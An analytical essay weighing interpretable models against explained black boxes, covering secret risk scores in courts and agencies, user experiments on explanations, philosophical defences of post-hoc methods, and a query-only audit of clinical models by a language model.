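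Checking the answers can catch typing errors but not a bad formula. Loomis's expert witness testified that the judge didn't know whether COMPAS had compared him with people from Wisconsin or from another state. The court relied on Northpointe's guide to describe what the risk scores are based on, which the guide says is largely criminal history. Four years later, the company insisted that the guide was not a technical document.

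The court also assumed that a judge can combine the score with outside facts, which Rudin considers hard with any black box. COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, for example, and Rudin thinks many judges may not realise this. A simpler formula would not have helped Loomis or his judge if it had stayed secret.

### Cases with a different mix of causes

An Idaho dispute over Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes, was also mainly about secrecy. The state used a formula to set care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities. When it cut some of those budgets, it called the formula a trade secret. A federal court ordered the state to disclose the formula, which turned out to be an ordinary statistical one, and experts who examined it found serious flaws in the data behind it. In 2016 the court held that the budget tool violated due process.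 Disclosure worked because the formula was simple enough for experts to analyse, although the people whose budgets were cut still needed those experts.

Teachers in Houston faced both secrecy and complexity. The school district used a private company's software to estimate how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results, and it could dismiss teachers with low scores. The company kept its code secret. Each teacher's score also depended on the data for other teachers, so the district couldn't correct one score without recalculating the rest. In 2017 a federal judge let the teachers' due process claim go to trial, and the district settled. Publishing the equations would have let an expert repeat the calculation, but a teacher with only her own pupils' results still couldn't have checked her score.

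Courts have also ordered disclosure of software that hardly anyone can read. In *United States v. Ellis*, a court ordered Cybergenetics to show the defence the code of its DNA analysis program. A New Jersey court gave another defendant similar access in 2021, after hearing that the program had about 170,000 lines of code. To use this access, defendants need time and a paid expert.

People could see that BreezoMeter's air-quality readings during the 2018 wildfires were wrong, and Rudin notes that the Environmental Protection Agency's free index would have given a reliable result. Because BreezoMeter kept its method secret, nobody outside the company could tell whether the fault lay in the data, in a simple formula or in a model too complicated for its own makers to follow.

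### Why a secret model tends to become complicated

A simple score is hard to keep secret because a competitor who can submit invented cases and see the totals can work out the formula. If the score adds up points for six yes-or-no answers, seven cases are enough. One case with every answer set to no gives the starting total, and six more, each with a single answer changed to yes, give the points for each answer. With 130 answers, the competitor needs 131 cases. If the score also gives points for each of the 8,385 pairs of answers, the competitor needs more than 8,500. The extra terms protect the vendor's income by making the score harder to copy, even if they don't make its predictions more accurate.

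This supports Rudin's point that secrecy gives vendors an incentive to build complex models, but COMPAS is poor evidence that they act on it. Rudin and colleagues report that Northpointe describes the model as a logistic regression with a small set of transformed inputs. The company protected the model in court rather than by making it harder to copy.

Vendors can earn money from a model without keeping it secret. Northpointe was trying to patent its model, which would make the model public in return for exclusive rights for a limited time. Rudin suggests that a public body could pay a developer a lump sum and release the model. Rudin and colleagues accept that years of research deserve a reward, but they argue that academics have always been willing to do this work for the justice system. They may be right about building a model, but someone also has to maintain it and train the staff who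 use it, and academics have less reason to do that for decades.

### Does secrecy stop people from gaming the score?

Vendors and agencies also defend secrecy by arguing that people who know the formula will manipulate it. Rudin replies that a score people can game was probably badly designed. She argues that if a credit score measures creditworthiness properly, people can raise it only by becoming more creditworthy, which benefits everybody. She supports this with an analogy to product ratings but offers no measurement of how often people game published scores.

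Her reply works only for some inputs. Defendants can't change their age or erase their previous arrests, so publishing a rule list based on these gives them nothing to manipulate. But in the five-item loan score from the first section, a credit inquiry this month adds 2 points of risk. The applicant could remove those points by waiting a month, without becoming any more likely to repay. The item may predict default well and still be easy to game, because a good predictor of default need not cause it. Leaving it out might make the score less accurate.

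COMPAS has inputs of this kind too. One question asks how hard the person finds it to get a job above the minimum wage, and a defendant can easily lie about that. Keeping the weights secret offers little protection, because the questionnaires are public and anyone can guess which answer looks better, even without knowing how much it affects the score.

The case for secrecy is stronger when the people being scored can adjust their behaviour to the formula. If a tax office published the exact amount above which it audits deductions, some people would claim slightly less than that amount. This wouldn't make them honest, so Rudin's argument about creditworthiness doesn't apply. The case for secrecy is much weaker for parole and bail scores based mainly on age and past offences, which people can't change to get a better score.

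### Interpretable to the bank, hidden from its rivals

Rudin has since helped design a compromise for companies that want to keep their models secret. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* assumes that lenders will not use an interpretable model if rivals can easily copy it. Under this design, the lender's staff can read the whole model, but a refused applicant gets only one reason, which the lender deliberately makes narrower than the rule it applied.

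Suppose the model rejects anyone with an income below $5,000. The bank tells a 20-year-old applicant that it rejects people aged 20 or younger with an income below $5,000. This is true, but it doesn't reveal that the model also rejects older people with the same income. FaithfulDefense, the algorithm that generates such explanations, starts with a rule that the applicant meets and adds a few other facts about her, chosen so that the combined description fits as few people in the bank's data as possible.

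The researchers tested it on three credit datasets, including FICO's, against simulated attackers who could each submit 2,000 invented applications. On the FICO and German data, the attackers' copies of the model were usually worse than when the bank gave out its real rules, and sometimes no better than when it gave no reasons. The benefit was less clear on the third dataset. None of the reasons applied to anyone the model would approve, whereas LIME's explanations applied to about 20 percent of the approved applicants in the FICO data. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker who submits enough applications can copy any model.

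They call the narrowed reasons completely faithful. They argue that the bank could have split its income rule into one rule for people up to 20 and another for everyone older, which would change no decisions and make the stated reason a real rule. But the existing model doesn't use the applicant's age. She might reasonably wait until she turns 21 and apply again, and the bank would refuse her again. The bank would warn her that there may be other reasons for its decision, but not that one of the conditions it listed made no difference.

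The scheme gives the bank's staff a model simple enough to understand but keeps it secret from everyone else. An applicant can check whether the facts stated about her are correct, which is roughly what the Wisconsin court offered Loomis, and she also learns of a combination of facts that always leads to refusal. She still can't examine the whole model for discrimination or work out the easiest way to get approved. The scheme is meant for lenders, insurers, employers and landlords, who have competitors. A parole board has no competitors, and it can pay for a model once and publish it.

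## Do people decide better with interpretable models or with explanations?

People can predict the output of a small interpretable model more accurately than that of a black box, but experiments haven't shown that this leads them to better decisions. Explanations of black boxes have improved experts' decisions in some studies and made no clear difference in others. Few experiments directly compare interpretable models with explained black boxes, and most compare black boxes with and without explanations.

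These experiments measure four different outcomes. Suppose a loan officer uses a model that predicts default. Researchers can test whether she can work out what the model will predict for a new applicant, which they call simulating the model. They can also test whether she trusts the model enough to follow its predictions, whether she notices its errors, and whether her decisions improve, so that she approves more people who will repay and fewer who won't. A good result on one outcome doesn't guarantee a good result on another. An officer who follows every prediction catches none of the model's errors, but her decisions still improve if the model predicts default better than she does.

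### Predicting what the model will do

Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, asked 1,000 people to work out the yes-or-no output of a decision tree, a logistic regression and a neural network. The models had two to five inputs with no real-world meaning, and the network had only three hidden units. Participants then worked out the output again after one input changed slightly. The table covers the 930 people who passed a simple arithmetic check and said they had tried their best.

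| Model | Right on the first record | Right after the change | Right on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 25% |

The ranking fits the usual view of which models are interpretable, but logistic regression did badly for a model with at most five inputs. If everyone who couldn't do the calculation guessed, a score of 64 percent means only about 27 percent could do it. Participants had to multiply by decimals and then apply a formula with an exponent. A point score that uses small whole numbers and a printed risk table avoids both steps, so the result is a reason to prefer one to a published equation.

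The largest series of experiments used apartments in New York City. For *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) recruited 3,800 people online for four experiments, including 1,250 for the first. In the first experiment, everyone saw eight facts about each apartment, such as its size and number of bathrooms. Most participants also had a linear model, which used either two of the facts or all eight and either showed or hid its coefficients. All versions made the same predictions for ordinary apartments, so any difference in behaviour came from how the model looked. Those with a model first guessed what it would predict, then saw its prediction and estimated the selling price.

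| Model | Average error in guessing the prediction | Average error in estimating the price |
|---|---|---|
| Two inputs, visible | $132,000 | $233,000 |
| Eight inputs, visible | $261,000 | $248,000 |
| Two inputs, hidden | $206,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight inputs, hidden | $239,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | | $331,000 |

People who could see how the two-input model worked were much better at guessing its predictions, but their price estimates were no better than those of people using a model whose workings were hidden. Having any model improved the estimates far more than seeing how it worked.

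Post-hoc explanations can also make a model more predictable. Hatherley and colleagues cite an experiment by Wang and Yin in which explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change when its input changed. Only a direct comparison can show whether people predict better with explanations or with an interpretable model.

### What a refused borrower learns

*Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (John-Mathews, 2021) compared an interpretable model with post-hoc explanations in a study of 400 French adults. Participants imagined that a bank's algorithm had refused them a loan of €1,500 over 26 months. One group received no explanation, and another saw the bank's point score, which had six inputs. The other two groups were told that a neural network had made the decision. One of them saw each input's share in the decision, calculated with a SHAP-type method,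 and the other saw two counterfactuals, one for the loan amount and one for its duration. The score and the network both had an AUC of about 0.8.

Each participant answered two questions on each of three topics. The table gives the average number of correct answers out of two.

| Topic | No explanation | Point score | SHAP-type shares | Counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether an input helped or hurt the application | 1.06 | 1.36 | 1.52 | 1.16 |
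| How to change the loan request to improve the chances | 0.49 | 1.36 | 0.55 | 1.05 |
| What other changes would do | 0.78 | 1.22 | 0.80 | 0.56 |

SHAP-type shares were best for explaining the decision already made, which is their intended purpose. They hardly helped people work out how to get approved, although people who received them felt more able to do so than people with no explanation. The limited help fits the mathematics of SHAP, since two models can give the same shares and still respond differently to a change in the input.

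The counterfactuals covered exactly the two changes that the second topic asked about, but people still did better with the point score. One correct answer, surprisingly, was that asking for €3,500 instead of €1,500 improved the chances. The third topic concerned inputs the counterfactuals didn't mention, and people who received counterfactuals did worse on it than people who received no explanation.

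This experiment provides the most direct support for Rudin's position among these experiments, because it compares a readable model with two kinds of explanation and tests what people learned. John-Mathews calls the results preliminary. Each group had only 100 people, and the significance tests compare each explanation with no explanation, not with the point score. Participants also took the position of borrowers facing a single imaginary refusal, so the study provides little evidence about whether a loan officer would make better decisions with the score.

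Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, reached a less favourable result with models for public policy. They found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability, which agrees with Rudin, but interpretable models were no easier to explain to users than black boxes. One possible reason they give is that extra information about a model can confuse people and make them do worse on tests of understanding. A six-item score may be small enough to avoid that problem.

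### Noticing the model's mistakes

Rudin argues that people can correct an interpretable model more easily when they know something it doesn't take into account. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested a similar claim by including an invented apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and only 726 square feet. The two-input model set the price far too high because it added $350,000 for every bathroom, which someone could see by reading the coefficients.

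But people who saw the model's coefficients corrected its inflated prediction less than people who didn't. The groups' average estimates ranged from $1.25 million to $1.48 million. The second experiment, with prices divided by ten to match typical American ones, gave the same result.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the coefficients distracted people from the odd layout. In their third experiment, people estimated every price before they learned about the model, and those who could see the model no longer did worse. The fourth experiment added a warning that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. With the warning, people corrected visible and hidden models about equally well, but without it they again did worse with the visible one.

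Seeing the model did not help people correct its mistakes in any of the four experiments. This is evidence against Rudin's claim, but the participants were members of the public paid a few dollars to estimate prices, and a doctor who uses the same score every week may learn not to be distracted by the numbers. The experiments also compared the visible model with an unexplained black box, so they don't show that an explanation would have worked better.

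Readability did help the researchers. They designed the misleading apartments by reading the coefficients and seeing that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms. The pneumonia team likewise found the asthma pattern while examining a model before anyone used it on patients. Both cases suggest that interpretability is more useful to people who have time to inspect a model than to people who must decide one case after another.

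The best-known medical test of whether explanations help people detect a model's errors is a 2023 trial by Jabbour and colleagues. In it, 457 hospital clinicians in 13 American states diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure from written descriptions, test results and chest X-rays. The clinicians were right 73.0 percent of the time without AI. A normal model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 when it came with image explanations. A deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 with explanations. The explanations therefore recovered 2.3 points (before rounding), but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so they may have lowered accuracy slightly more or recovered over half of the loss.

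One of the biased models predicted age, though the clinicians were told it predicted pneumonia. An image in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows the model's explanation highlighting the collarbones and spine instead of the lungs. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it.

The trial shows that clinicians can miss a model's fault even when an explanation points to it. No group had an interpretable model, so the trial can't show whether one would have helped. A point score that gave most of its points for age would make the same fault visible, but the apartment experiments give reason to doubt that a busy clinician would notice it.

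### Trust and automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice instead of looking carefully at the evidence. Hatherley and colleagues, who defend post-hoc explanations, cite a study by Vered and colleagues in which explanations failed to reduce this bias and sometimes increased it. They also cite Eiband and colleagues, who found that people reported trusting advice about as much after a meaningless explanation as after a real one. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* calls this danger a "white box paradox", in which a persuasive explanation of wrong advice makes people trust a system more than they should.

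People can also misuse interpretable models. Kaur and colleagues studied data scientists using two tools, one that fits additive models and one that calculates SHAP values, and found that the data scientists overtrusted and misused both. Checking models is their job, so even trained readers can draw the wrong conclusions from a readable format.

What people say about trust may not match what they do. In the first apartment experiment, people were slightly more confident in the visible two-input model than in the hidden eight-input one, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, but they followed both equally closely. The third experiment measured how far people moved towards the model's prediction:

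weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

An officer who puts an applicant's risk at 40 percent, sees a prediction of 60 and settles on 50 gives the model a weight of 0.5. On average, people gave about the same weight to the visible two-input model as to the hidden eight-input one. Trusting the visible model more would have helped them, because they would have estimated ordinary prices better by simply adopting the predictions.

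Changing how people use a model may matter more than changing how much of it they can see. Hatherley and colleagues suggest making users wait 30 seconds, or record their own judgement, before seeing the advice. The third apartment experiment is consistent with the second suggestion, because the harm from seeing the coefficients disappeared when people estimated prices first.

### Do explanations improve decisions?

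*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) provides some of the strongest evidence that explanations can help experts. In the study, 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed one. Every radiologist saw an AI score for each image, and about half also saw a heatmap of the regions behind the score. The heatmaps raised balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on images with and without lesions) from 79.1 to 83.8 percent.

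Both groups found 90.4 percent of the lesions, so the whole improvement came from fewer false alarms. Judging by the reported averages, radiologists correctly cleared about 77 percent of the 43 healthy images, up from about 68 percent, a difference of about four images.

In the study by Senoner and colleagues, heatmaps improved radiologists' decisions mainly by making them more likely to agree with a model that was usually right. Radiologists with heatmaps accepted 82.1 percent of the model's correct predictions, compared with 72.4 percent for those without. They overruled only 50.8 percent of its wrong predictions, compared with 57.7 percent, but the model was wrong on just five images, so this difference may be due to chance. Senoner and colleagues conclude that heatmaps also made experts more likely to overrule wrong predictions, and Hatherley and colleagues repeat this, but the radiologists'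 results don't support it.

A study by the same researchers at a Siemens factory gave better evidence that explanations help people catch a model's errors. In it, 48 workers inspected images of 200 circuit boards. Heatmaps raised their balanced accuracy from 88.6 to 96.3 percent, and the share of wrong predictions they overruled rose from 86.4 to 96.9 percent. A worker can look at the highlighted spot and see whether a component is missing. A loan officer can't check a SHAP value this way, because nothing in the applicant's file shows whether a high balance should add 10 points of risk or 20.

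Other experts gained less from explanations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports a study of 35 neurosurgeons who read 25 brain scans, first alone, then with an AI prediction, and finally with both the prediction and a saliency map. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 percent with the prediction. Adding the map raised it to 88.5 percent, but that gain was not statistically significant. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* found that AI assistance improved results in 76 of 87 studies that compared it with people working alone, but explanations and displays of uncertainty had mixed effects.

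The choice of test cases can make explanations look better than they are. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases in which the AI's advice was correct. When the advice is always correct, anything that makes people follow it more often improves their accuracy, including a misleading explanation.

How much explanations help also depends on the task. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) measures an explanation's value as people's accuracy with it minus their accuracy without it. It reanalyses two earlier experiments, one on spotting deceptive texts and one on judging whether a text was positive or negative. All three kinds of explanation reliably improved people's detection of deception, but their value differed substantially between the two tasks.

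All these studies test whether an explanation is better than none. More recent studies often do the same. For example, *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) compared loan decisions made without AI, with a prediction alone, and with four kinds of explanation, but had no separate group using an interpretable model. A hospital choosing between a point score and a neural network with heatmaps needs an experiment in which some doctors use one and some use the other, on cases where each model is sometimes wrong.

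### When a transparent model becomes unreadable

When the apartment experiments used ordinary apartments, people who could see the eight-input model's coefficients were worse at guessing its predictions than people who couldn't see any coefficients, and their price estimates were the least accurate of all the groups that had a model. Eight inputs may have been too many, since Rudin and colleagues put the limit on what people can keep in mind at about seven things. Another possible cause is that the model subtracted money for additional rooms, to correct for overlap with bedrooms and bathrooms, and participants may have taken this for an error.

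Slack and colleagues measured a model's size by counting the operations a computer performs to reach an answer. In one of their trees, a record that passed five tests needed 17 operations and a record that passed ten needed 32. People's accuracy fell clearly as the count rose for trees, but not for logistic regression or neural networks, where the counts varied less. Some people spent more than half an hour simulating a network. In six earlier experiments with 900 participants in total, Lage and colleagues found that more complicated sets of rules slowed people down without significantly reducing their accuracy. Complexity may therefore slow people down before it causes mistakes, and a doctor on a ward may not have the extra time.

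A model can also be fully public and still too long to read. The seven-condition loan scorecard in *How Simple Can It Get?* began as an equation that multiplied 42 inputs raised to different powers. Removing all but about seven inputs lowered its score for picking out defaulters only from 0.886 to 0.885, on a measure where guessing scores 0.101 and a perfect model scores 1. Turning the shorter equation into a scorecard reduced the score to 0.329. The researchers split each input at its median without looking for better cut-offs, so a scorecard optimized from the start might lose much less. But their result shows that shortening a model can hurt its performance far less than making its arithmetic easier.

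In the same paper, 36 people judged the shorter versions. They found the rules and scorecards easier than the equation, but for each of the four versions, at least 92 percent of answers correctly identified how a given condition affected the prediction. The 14 people with a background in finance or risk chose the verbal rule in 57 percent of their assessments and a points or tally version in 29 percent. The 20 AI researchers chose points or tallies 72 percent of the time. If a bank let its data scientists pick the most readable version, they might pick one that its loan officers like less.

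These limits on size matter because much of the best evidence that interpretable models are as accurate as black boxes comes from additive models, which can have dozens of curves and two-way charts. The experiments that tested whether people can work with a readable model mostly used between two and eight inputs. An additive model may still help an analyst who studies one curve at a time, but it would be a mistake to assume that one model will have both the accuracy of the large models and the ease of use of the small ones.

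## How do defenders of post-hoc explanation reply?

Defenders of post-hoc explanation mostly accept that explanations misdescribe black boxes in places, but they deny that this makes the explanations worthless or means that hospitals and banks should give up black boxes. Their replies are not all consistent with each other. One reply is that tested accuracy matters more than explanation, which would make post-hoc explanations unnecessary too.

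### Can a false account give real understanding?

In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, Fleisher (2022) breaks the objection to methods such as LIME into three premises. They are that the explanation computes a different function from the black box, that its output sometimes differs from the black box's, and that anything with both defects probably gives people little understanding. Fleisher grants the first two premises but rejects the third, because many scientific models have the same defects and scientists still learn from them.

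One example is the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which relates the pressure P and volume V of a gas to its amount n and temperature T, with R a constant. The law falsely assumes that molecules don't attract one another, and it fails at high pressure. At low pressure the attraction hardly matters, so leaving it out helps a student see what the pressure does depend on. Philosophers call this kind of deliberate falsehood an idealization.

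Fleisher finds the same benefits in LIME. It replaces a network with a weighted sum that a person could work out on paper. It sets the influence of minor inputs to zero, so the reader can see that they made little difference. It also uses only records close to the applicant's own, which is useful because small changes are the ones she is most likely to make.

In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Páez compares explanatory models to a subway map, which distorts distances but must show the lines, stations and intersections correctly. He says an explanatory model must be as faithful as possible, with its limits fully disclosed. He is more critical of explanations of single decisions. He argues that someone who changes one input and watches the output gets only a weak generalization from a few trials, and needs some grasp of the whole model to understand the decision.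 His defence therefore supports a bank that gives its staff a surrogate tree with the known errors marked more strongly than one that sends a refused applicant a bare list of SHAP values.

Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, accepts that an idealization isn't bad just because it is false, and asks how to tell good ones from bad ones. Her example of a bad one comes from a Dutch government model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, the model assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only five kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. This put too much of the blame on farms, and the assumption was later dropped.

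Sullivan applies a theory on which a good idealization distorts only what makes no difference to the result. Physicists can check this for the gas law by adding correction terms, which shrink to almost nothing at low pressure. Sullivan suggests two similar checks for explanations. The first requires the explanation to give the same output as the black box for every input. LIME and SHAP fail it, since even the best method in one comparison agreed with the black box only about 85 percent of the time. The second removes every feature that the explanation treats as irrelevant and requires the decision to stay the same. Sullivan knows of no experiment that has tried this, but she doubts that LIME and SHAP would reliably pass, because researchers have built models that fool both.

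The bank from the first section could try the second check on its applicant. Suppose LIME attributes her refusal to her balances and her recent inquiry and treats the other inputs as irrelevant. The bank would hold those two facts fixed, vary everything else across realistic values, and see whether the ensemble still refused her. If it always did, "We refuse anyone with these balances and this inquiry" would be true for every record the bank tried, rather than a useful falsehood. If the ensemble approved some of the altered records, the omitted inputs did matter and the comparison with the gas law would fail. So where the idealization reply succeeds, the explanation tends to be partial but true, which is compatible with Rudin's argument about fidelity.

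The comparison with physics has two other weak points. Physicists know roughly where the gas law breaks down, as Sullivan notes, but a borrower who is refused a loan doesn't know where LIME does. Physicists also have to study the gases that exist, while a bank can replace its model with a simpler one. Fleisher says there is "strong reason" to use an interpretable model where it is about as accurate. He also admits that explanation methods often disagree and that successful uses may still be rare. He concludes only that post-hoc methods can in principle give understanding.

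### Do people hold machines to a double standard?

Some defenders reply that human experts also explain their decisions after the fact. A radiologist who says that a shadow looked malignant may not know what prompted her judgement. John Zerilli and colleagues asked in 2019 whether people demand more transparency from algorithms than from one another, and Hatherley and colleagues use this point to defend post-hoc explanations in medicine. They argue that hospitals rely on human explanations even though these are often biased and encourage overconfidence, so critics need to say why SHAP should meet a higher standard. Oh (2024) goes further in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, arguing that explanations of networks may be easier to check than explanations by experts, because researchers can systematically inspect a network's internal states but not a radiologist's mind.

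This is a good reply to anyone who rejects explained networks but accepts unexplained human judgement, though it is weaker against Rudin, who compares black boxes with interpretable models. Even if a SHAP chart were as accurate as a doctor's account of her own thinking, a point score would still show exactly how it reached its total. The double standard matters most where no accurate interpretable model exists, because the choice is then between a fallible expert and an explained network.

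An example from Hatherley and colleagues also shows what a person loses when the stated reason isn't the real one. A manager turns down a proposal, saying there is no money for it. The shortage is real and justifies the refusal, but the manager is actually worried about how the change would affect their own job, and would still refuse if the money arrived. Hatherley and colleagues accept that such a justification can't reliably guide anyone's actions. A refused borrower has the same problem as the person who made the proposal, because she needs to know what would change the decision. A doctor who receives a diagnosis from a network, however, can examine the patient and judge whether the stated reason holds up, so the reason may still be useful even if it didn't drive the output.

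Hatherley and colleagues reject what they call the "silver bullet" thesis, that the black box problem is a single problem with a single solution. They want hospitals to combine post-hoc explanations with what other philosophers call institutional explanations, which cover who designed a system, how they tried to avoid bias and how they worked with the people who use it. They also want doctors to learn how reliable the system is, what data it was trained on and where it tends to fail. This is sensible advice, but a hospital would want the same information about a point score. The post-hoc explanation also contributes less as this information supplies more of the justification.

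### The network that read the word "portable"

Rudin herself gives explanations some credit for finding faults. Her example is a neural network for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays, which John Zech and colleagues studied in 2018. *Ethical Implications of the Use of Language Analysis Technologies* recounts that the network did very well at first, but its performance collapsed on outside data. It had learned to recognise images from a machine in an intensive care unit, where most patients were at high risk. Rudin mentions the word "portable" printed on the images, which was a clue because hospitals use portable machines for patients who are too ill to move.

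Rudin wrote that even an explained black box would have revealed this. She also accepts that saliency maps can show which parts of an image a classifier ignores. She and her critics therefore agree that an incomplete explanation can help a developer look for a fault. But it was testing on outside data that exposed this network's failure, and the experiments with unknown shortcuts suggest that a saliency map is most useful after such a warning.

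Explanations can also make faults harder to find. Rudin points out that when a network with a post-hoc explanation behaves oddly, staff must troubleshoot two models, because either the network or its explanation could be wrong.

### Does a reliable model need an explanation?

Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. The philosopher Alex John London used such cases in 2019 to argue that, in medicine, properly testing a model's accuracy should matter more than being able to explain the model. In a related argument in 2021, Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma said that a doctor can be justified in believing an output because a reliable process produced it. According to Oh, Durán accepts three kinds of evidence for reliability: sound design and maintenance, the use of established science and expert assessment, and acceptance by scientific communities.

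Maya Krishnan argued in 2020 that interpretability is only a means to other ends. Hatherley and colleagues list three problems she identified: how doctors can justify relying on an output, detect discrimination, and resolve disagreements between the model and their own judgement. At least the first two can be addressed without reading the model. A hospital can measure accuracy on new patients, and it can compare error rates between groups, as ProPublica did for COMPAS without knowing its formula.

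London's argument defends black boxes without defending explanations, so someone who accepts it does not need Fleisher's. If a trial showed that patients do better when doctors follow a network, a LIME chart would add little to the case for following it, and might even do harm by giving doctors bad reasons to overrule good advice.

The comparison with drugs sets a high standard of evidence, though. Drug trials randomly assign patients to receive a treatment or not, while developers usually test predictive models on past records. More such testing would not have revealed the danger in what the pneumonia networks had apparently learned about asthma. A trial in which hospitals sent home patients the networks rated low-risk could have revealed it, but only by putting patients with asthma at risk, whereas a readable rule exposed the problem in advance.

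Hospitals also sometimes use models without waiting for proper tests, as they did with Epic's sepsis model. London could fairly reply that his argument never supported using that model, because nobody had shown it to be reliable.

This reply is hardest to defend when a doctor and a model disagree. Suppose a network that is right 90 percent of the time rates a patient as low-risk, but the doctor has noticed something that isn't in the record. The 90 percent is an average over many patients, so the doctor can't use it to work out whether the missing information would have changed the network's prediction. With a point score, she could at least see that the information was missing, although the apartment experiments give reason to doubt that she would adjust for it well.

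London's argument rests on reliability, so it permits either model if a point score and a neural network do equally well in the same trial. The argument counts against Rudin only where the black box is more accurate.

### Explanations that work with any model

LIME needs only a model's outputs, so it can explain any classifier. Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin argued in 2016 that this lets developers choose whichever model predicts best. A bank could replace its ensemble with a neural network and still send applicants the same kind of explanation. It could compare two very different models in the same terms before choosing one. It could also give its analysts longer explanations than it gives its customers. Rudin's approach would limit the bank to models that people can read.

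Rudin answers that this freedom to use any model is worth little if it doesn't improve predictions, and that the improvement is usually small on structured data about people. The freedom also benefits the developer, while the applicant bears the risk that the explanation is wrong. And an explanation method that accepts any model will also accept one that its owner has designed to produce misleading explanations.

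The argument is much stronger for people who had no say in the choice of model. A regulator who has to examine a vendor's product can't replace it with a rule list. She may not see the code, and may only be able to submit invented cases and look at the predictions.

### A blinded audit through queries alone

*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (Liu and Yang, November 2026) tested how much an auditor can learn in that position. Liu and Yang used records from a trial of 19,435 stroke patients, with 25 facts about each, to train four kinds of model: a logistic regression, an explainable boosting machine, a set of boosted trees and a neural network. They trained one model of each kind to predict death within six months and another to predict either death or dependency within six months. They then made three copies of each of these eight models and planted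 one flaw in each copy, which gave them 24 flawed models and eight clean ones.

The auditor was GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI. It could write code and submit any patients to the tool, but the tool returned only predictions. It audited every model three times without being told which ones were flawed, and a program judged its reports by rules that Liu and Yang had fixed beforehand.

They measured the flaws in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of a risk to one minus that risk. Subtracting 1 from the log-odds lowers a 50 percent risk to 27 percent.

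| Planted flaw | What it did | Runs that found it |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected subgroup | Lowered the log-odds by 1 for patients who shared two or three features | 24 of 24 |
| Reversed risk factor | Made an established danger, such as old age, appear protective | 21 of 24 |
| Implausible step | Raised or lowered the log-odds by 1 above an arbitrary age, blood pressure or delay | 24 of 24 |

The auditor found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs. All three failures were on the model with the smallest reversed effect. A typical audit took 16 minutes and a dozen rounds of code. Access to the weights of the two clean neural networks made the auditor's descriptions of them only marginally more accurate.

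The audits also produced many false or trivial alarms. Of the 1,089 reported problems that the program could check, 60 percent failed the check. Most of these described something real but very small, such as a slight step in a boosted tree, but 15 percent of the checkable reports described something that the program couldn't find in the model at all. The planted flaw headed the list in 68 of the 69 successful runs. However, 21 of the 24 audits of clean models also listed problems, and in 11 of them the program couldn't find the first one. A regulator who didn't know whether a model was flawed would therefore have to check the top item before believing it, which she could do with more queries and no patient data.

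The auditor also wrote a surrogate for each model, and these accounted for 97.6 percent of the variation in the models' log-odds, compared with 95.9 percent for a simpler surrogate fitted by an analyst. The auditor's typical surrogate had 128 terms, about three times as many as the analyst's, and Liu and Yang concede that no clinician could take this in at a glance. Rudin's worry about fidelity still applies as a matter of degree, because the more faithful description was too long to serve as an explanation for most people.

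The result is good evidence that someone with query access can find large flaws in a model they can't read. It is weaker evidence for language models as auditors, because a purpose-built script found all 24 flaws. The script had the advantage of a list of established risk factors, and whoever wrote it knew which kinds of flaw to look for. But the auditor's instructions also named the three kinds, so the test doesn't show what the auditor would find without that hint. No one tried to find the flaws by reading the interpretable models, so the study doesn't show whether querying a model works better than reading one.

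It also gives little support to the idea that developers need the freedom to use black boxes. The eight clean models had AUCs between 0.789 and 0.794, and the logistic regressions were at the top of that range.

### Explanations as a source of hypotheses

Scientists often care less about how a model works than about what it has learned about the world. Oh defends post-hoc explanations for this purpose. Researchers can draw a hypothesis from an explanation and test it with new measurements. The test result doesn't depend on whether the explanation described the model perfectly. An unfaithful explanation might therefore waste a researcher's time, but it needn't lead to a false conclusion.

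Oh's main example is a study by Klein and colleagues, who trained models to detect type 2 diabetes in stained sections of human pancreas. Researchers usually associate the disease with beta cells, which make insulin, but the explanations showed that the best model focused on two other kinds of hormone-producing cell and on nerve structures. The explanations also led the team to measure the distance between fat cells and the islets, the clusters that contain the hormone-producing cells. This distance was shorter in people with diabetes, even after the team allowed for age, sex and body mass index. The finding suggests that substances released by fat cells may affect the islets, a hypothesis biologists can now test.

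Rudin can accept nearly all of this. Her argument concerns decisions about people, and she allows analysts to explore data with a black box. Oh limits his claim to scientific uses of models that researchers can access freely. He acknowledges that he relies on one case study and hasn't worked out how to measure whether an explanation stays within proper bounds.

Oh also argues that an interpretable model is an imperfect picture of the world, just as an explanation is an imperfect picture of a model, so anyone who accepts the first imperfection should accept the second. But an explained black box has both, because the model may be wrong about the borrower and the explanation may be wrong about the model. Someone using a rule list has only the first error to worry about, and can see the rule that caused it.

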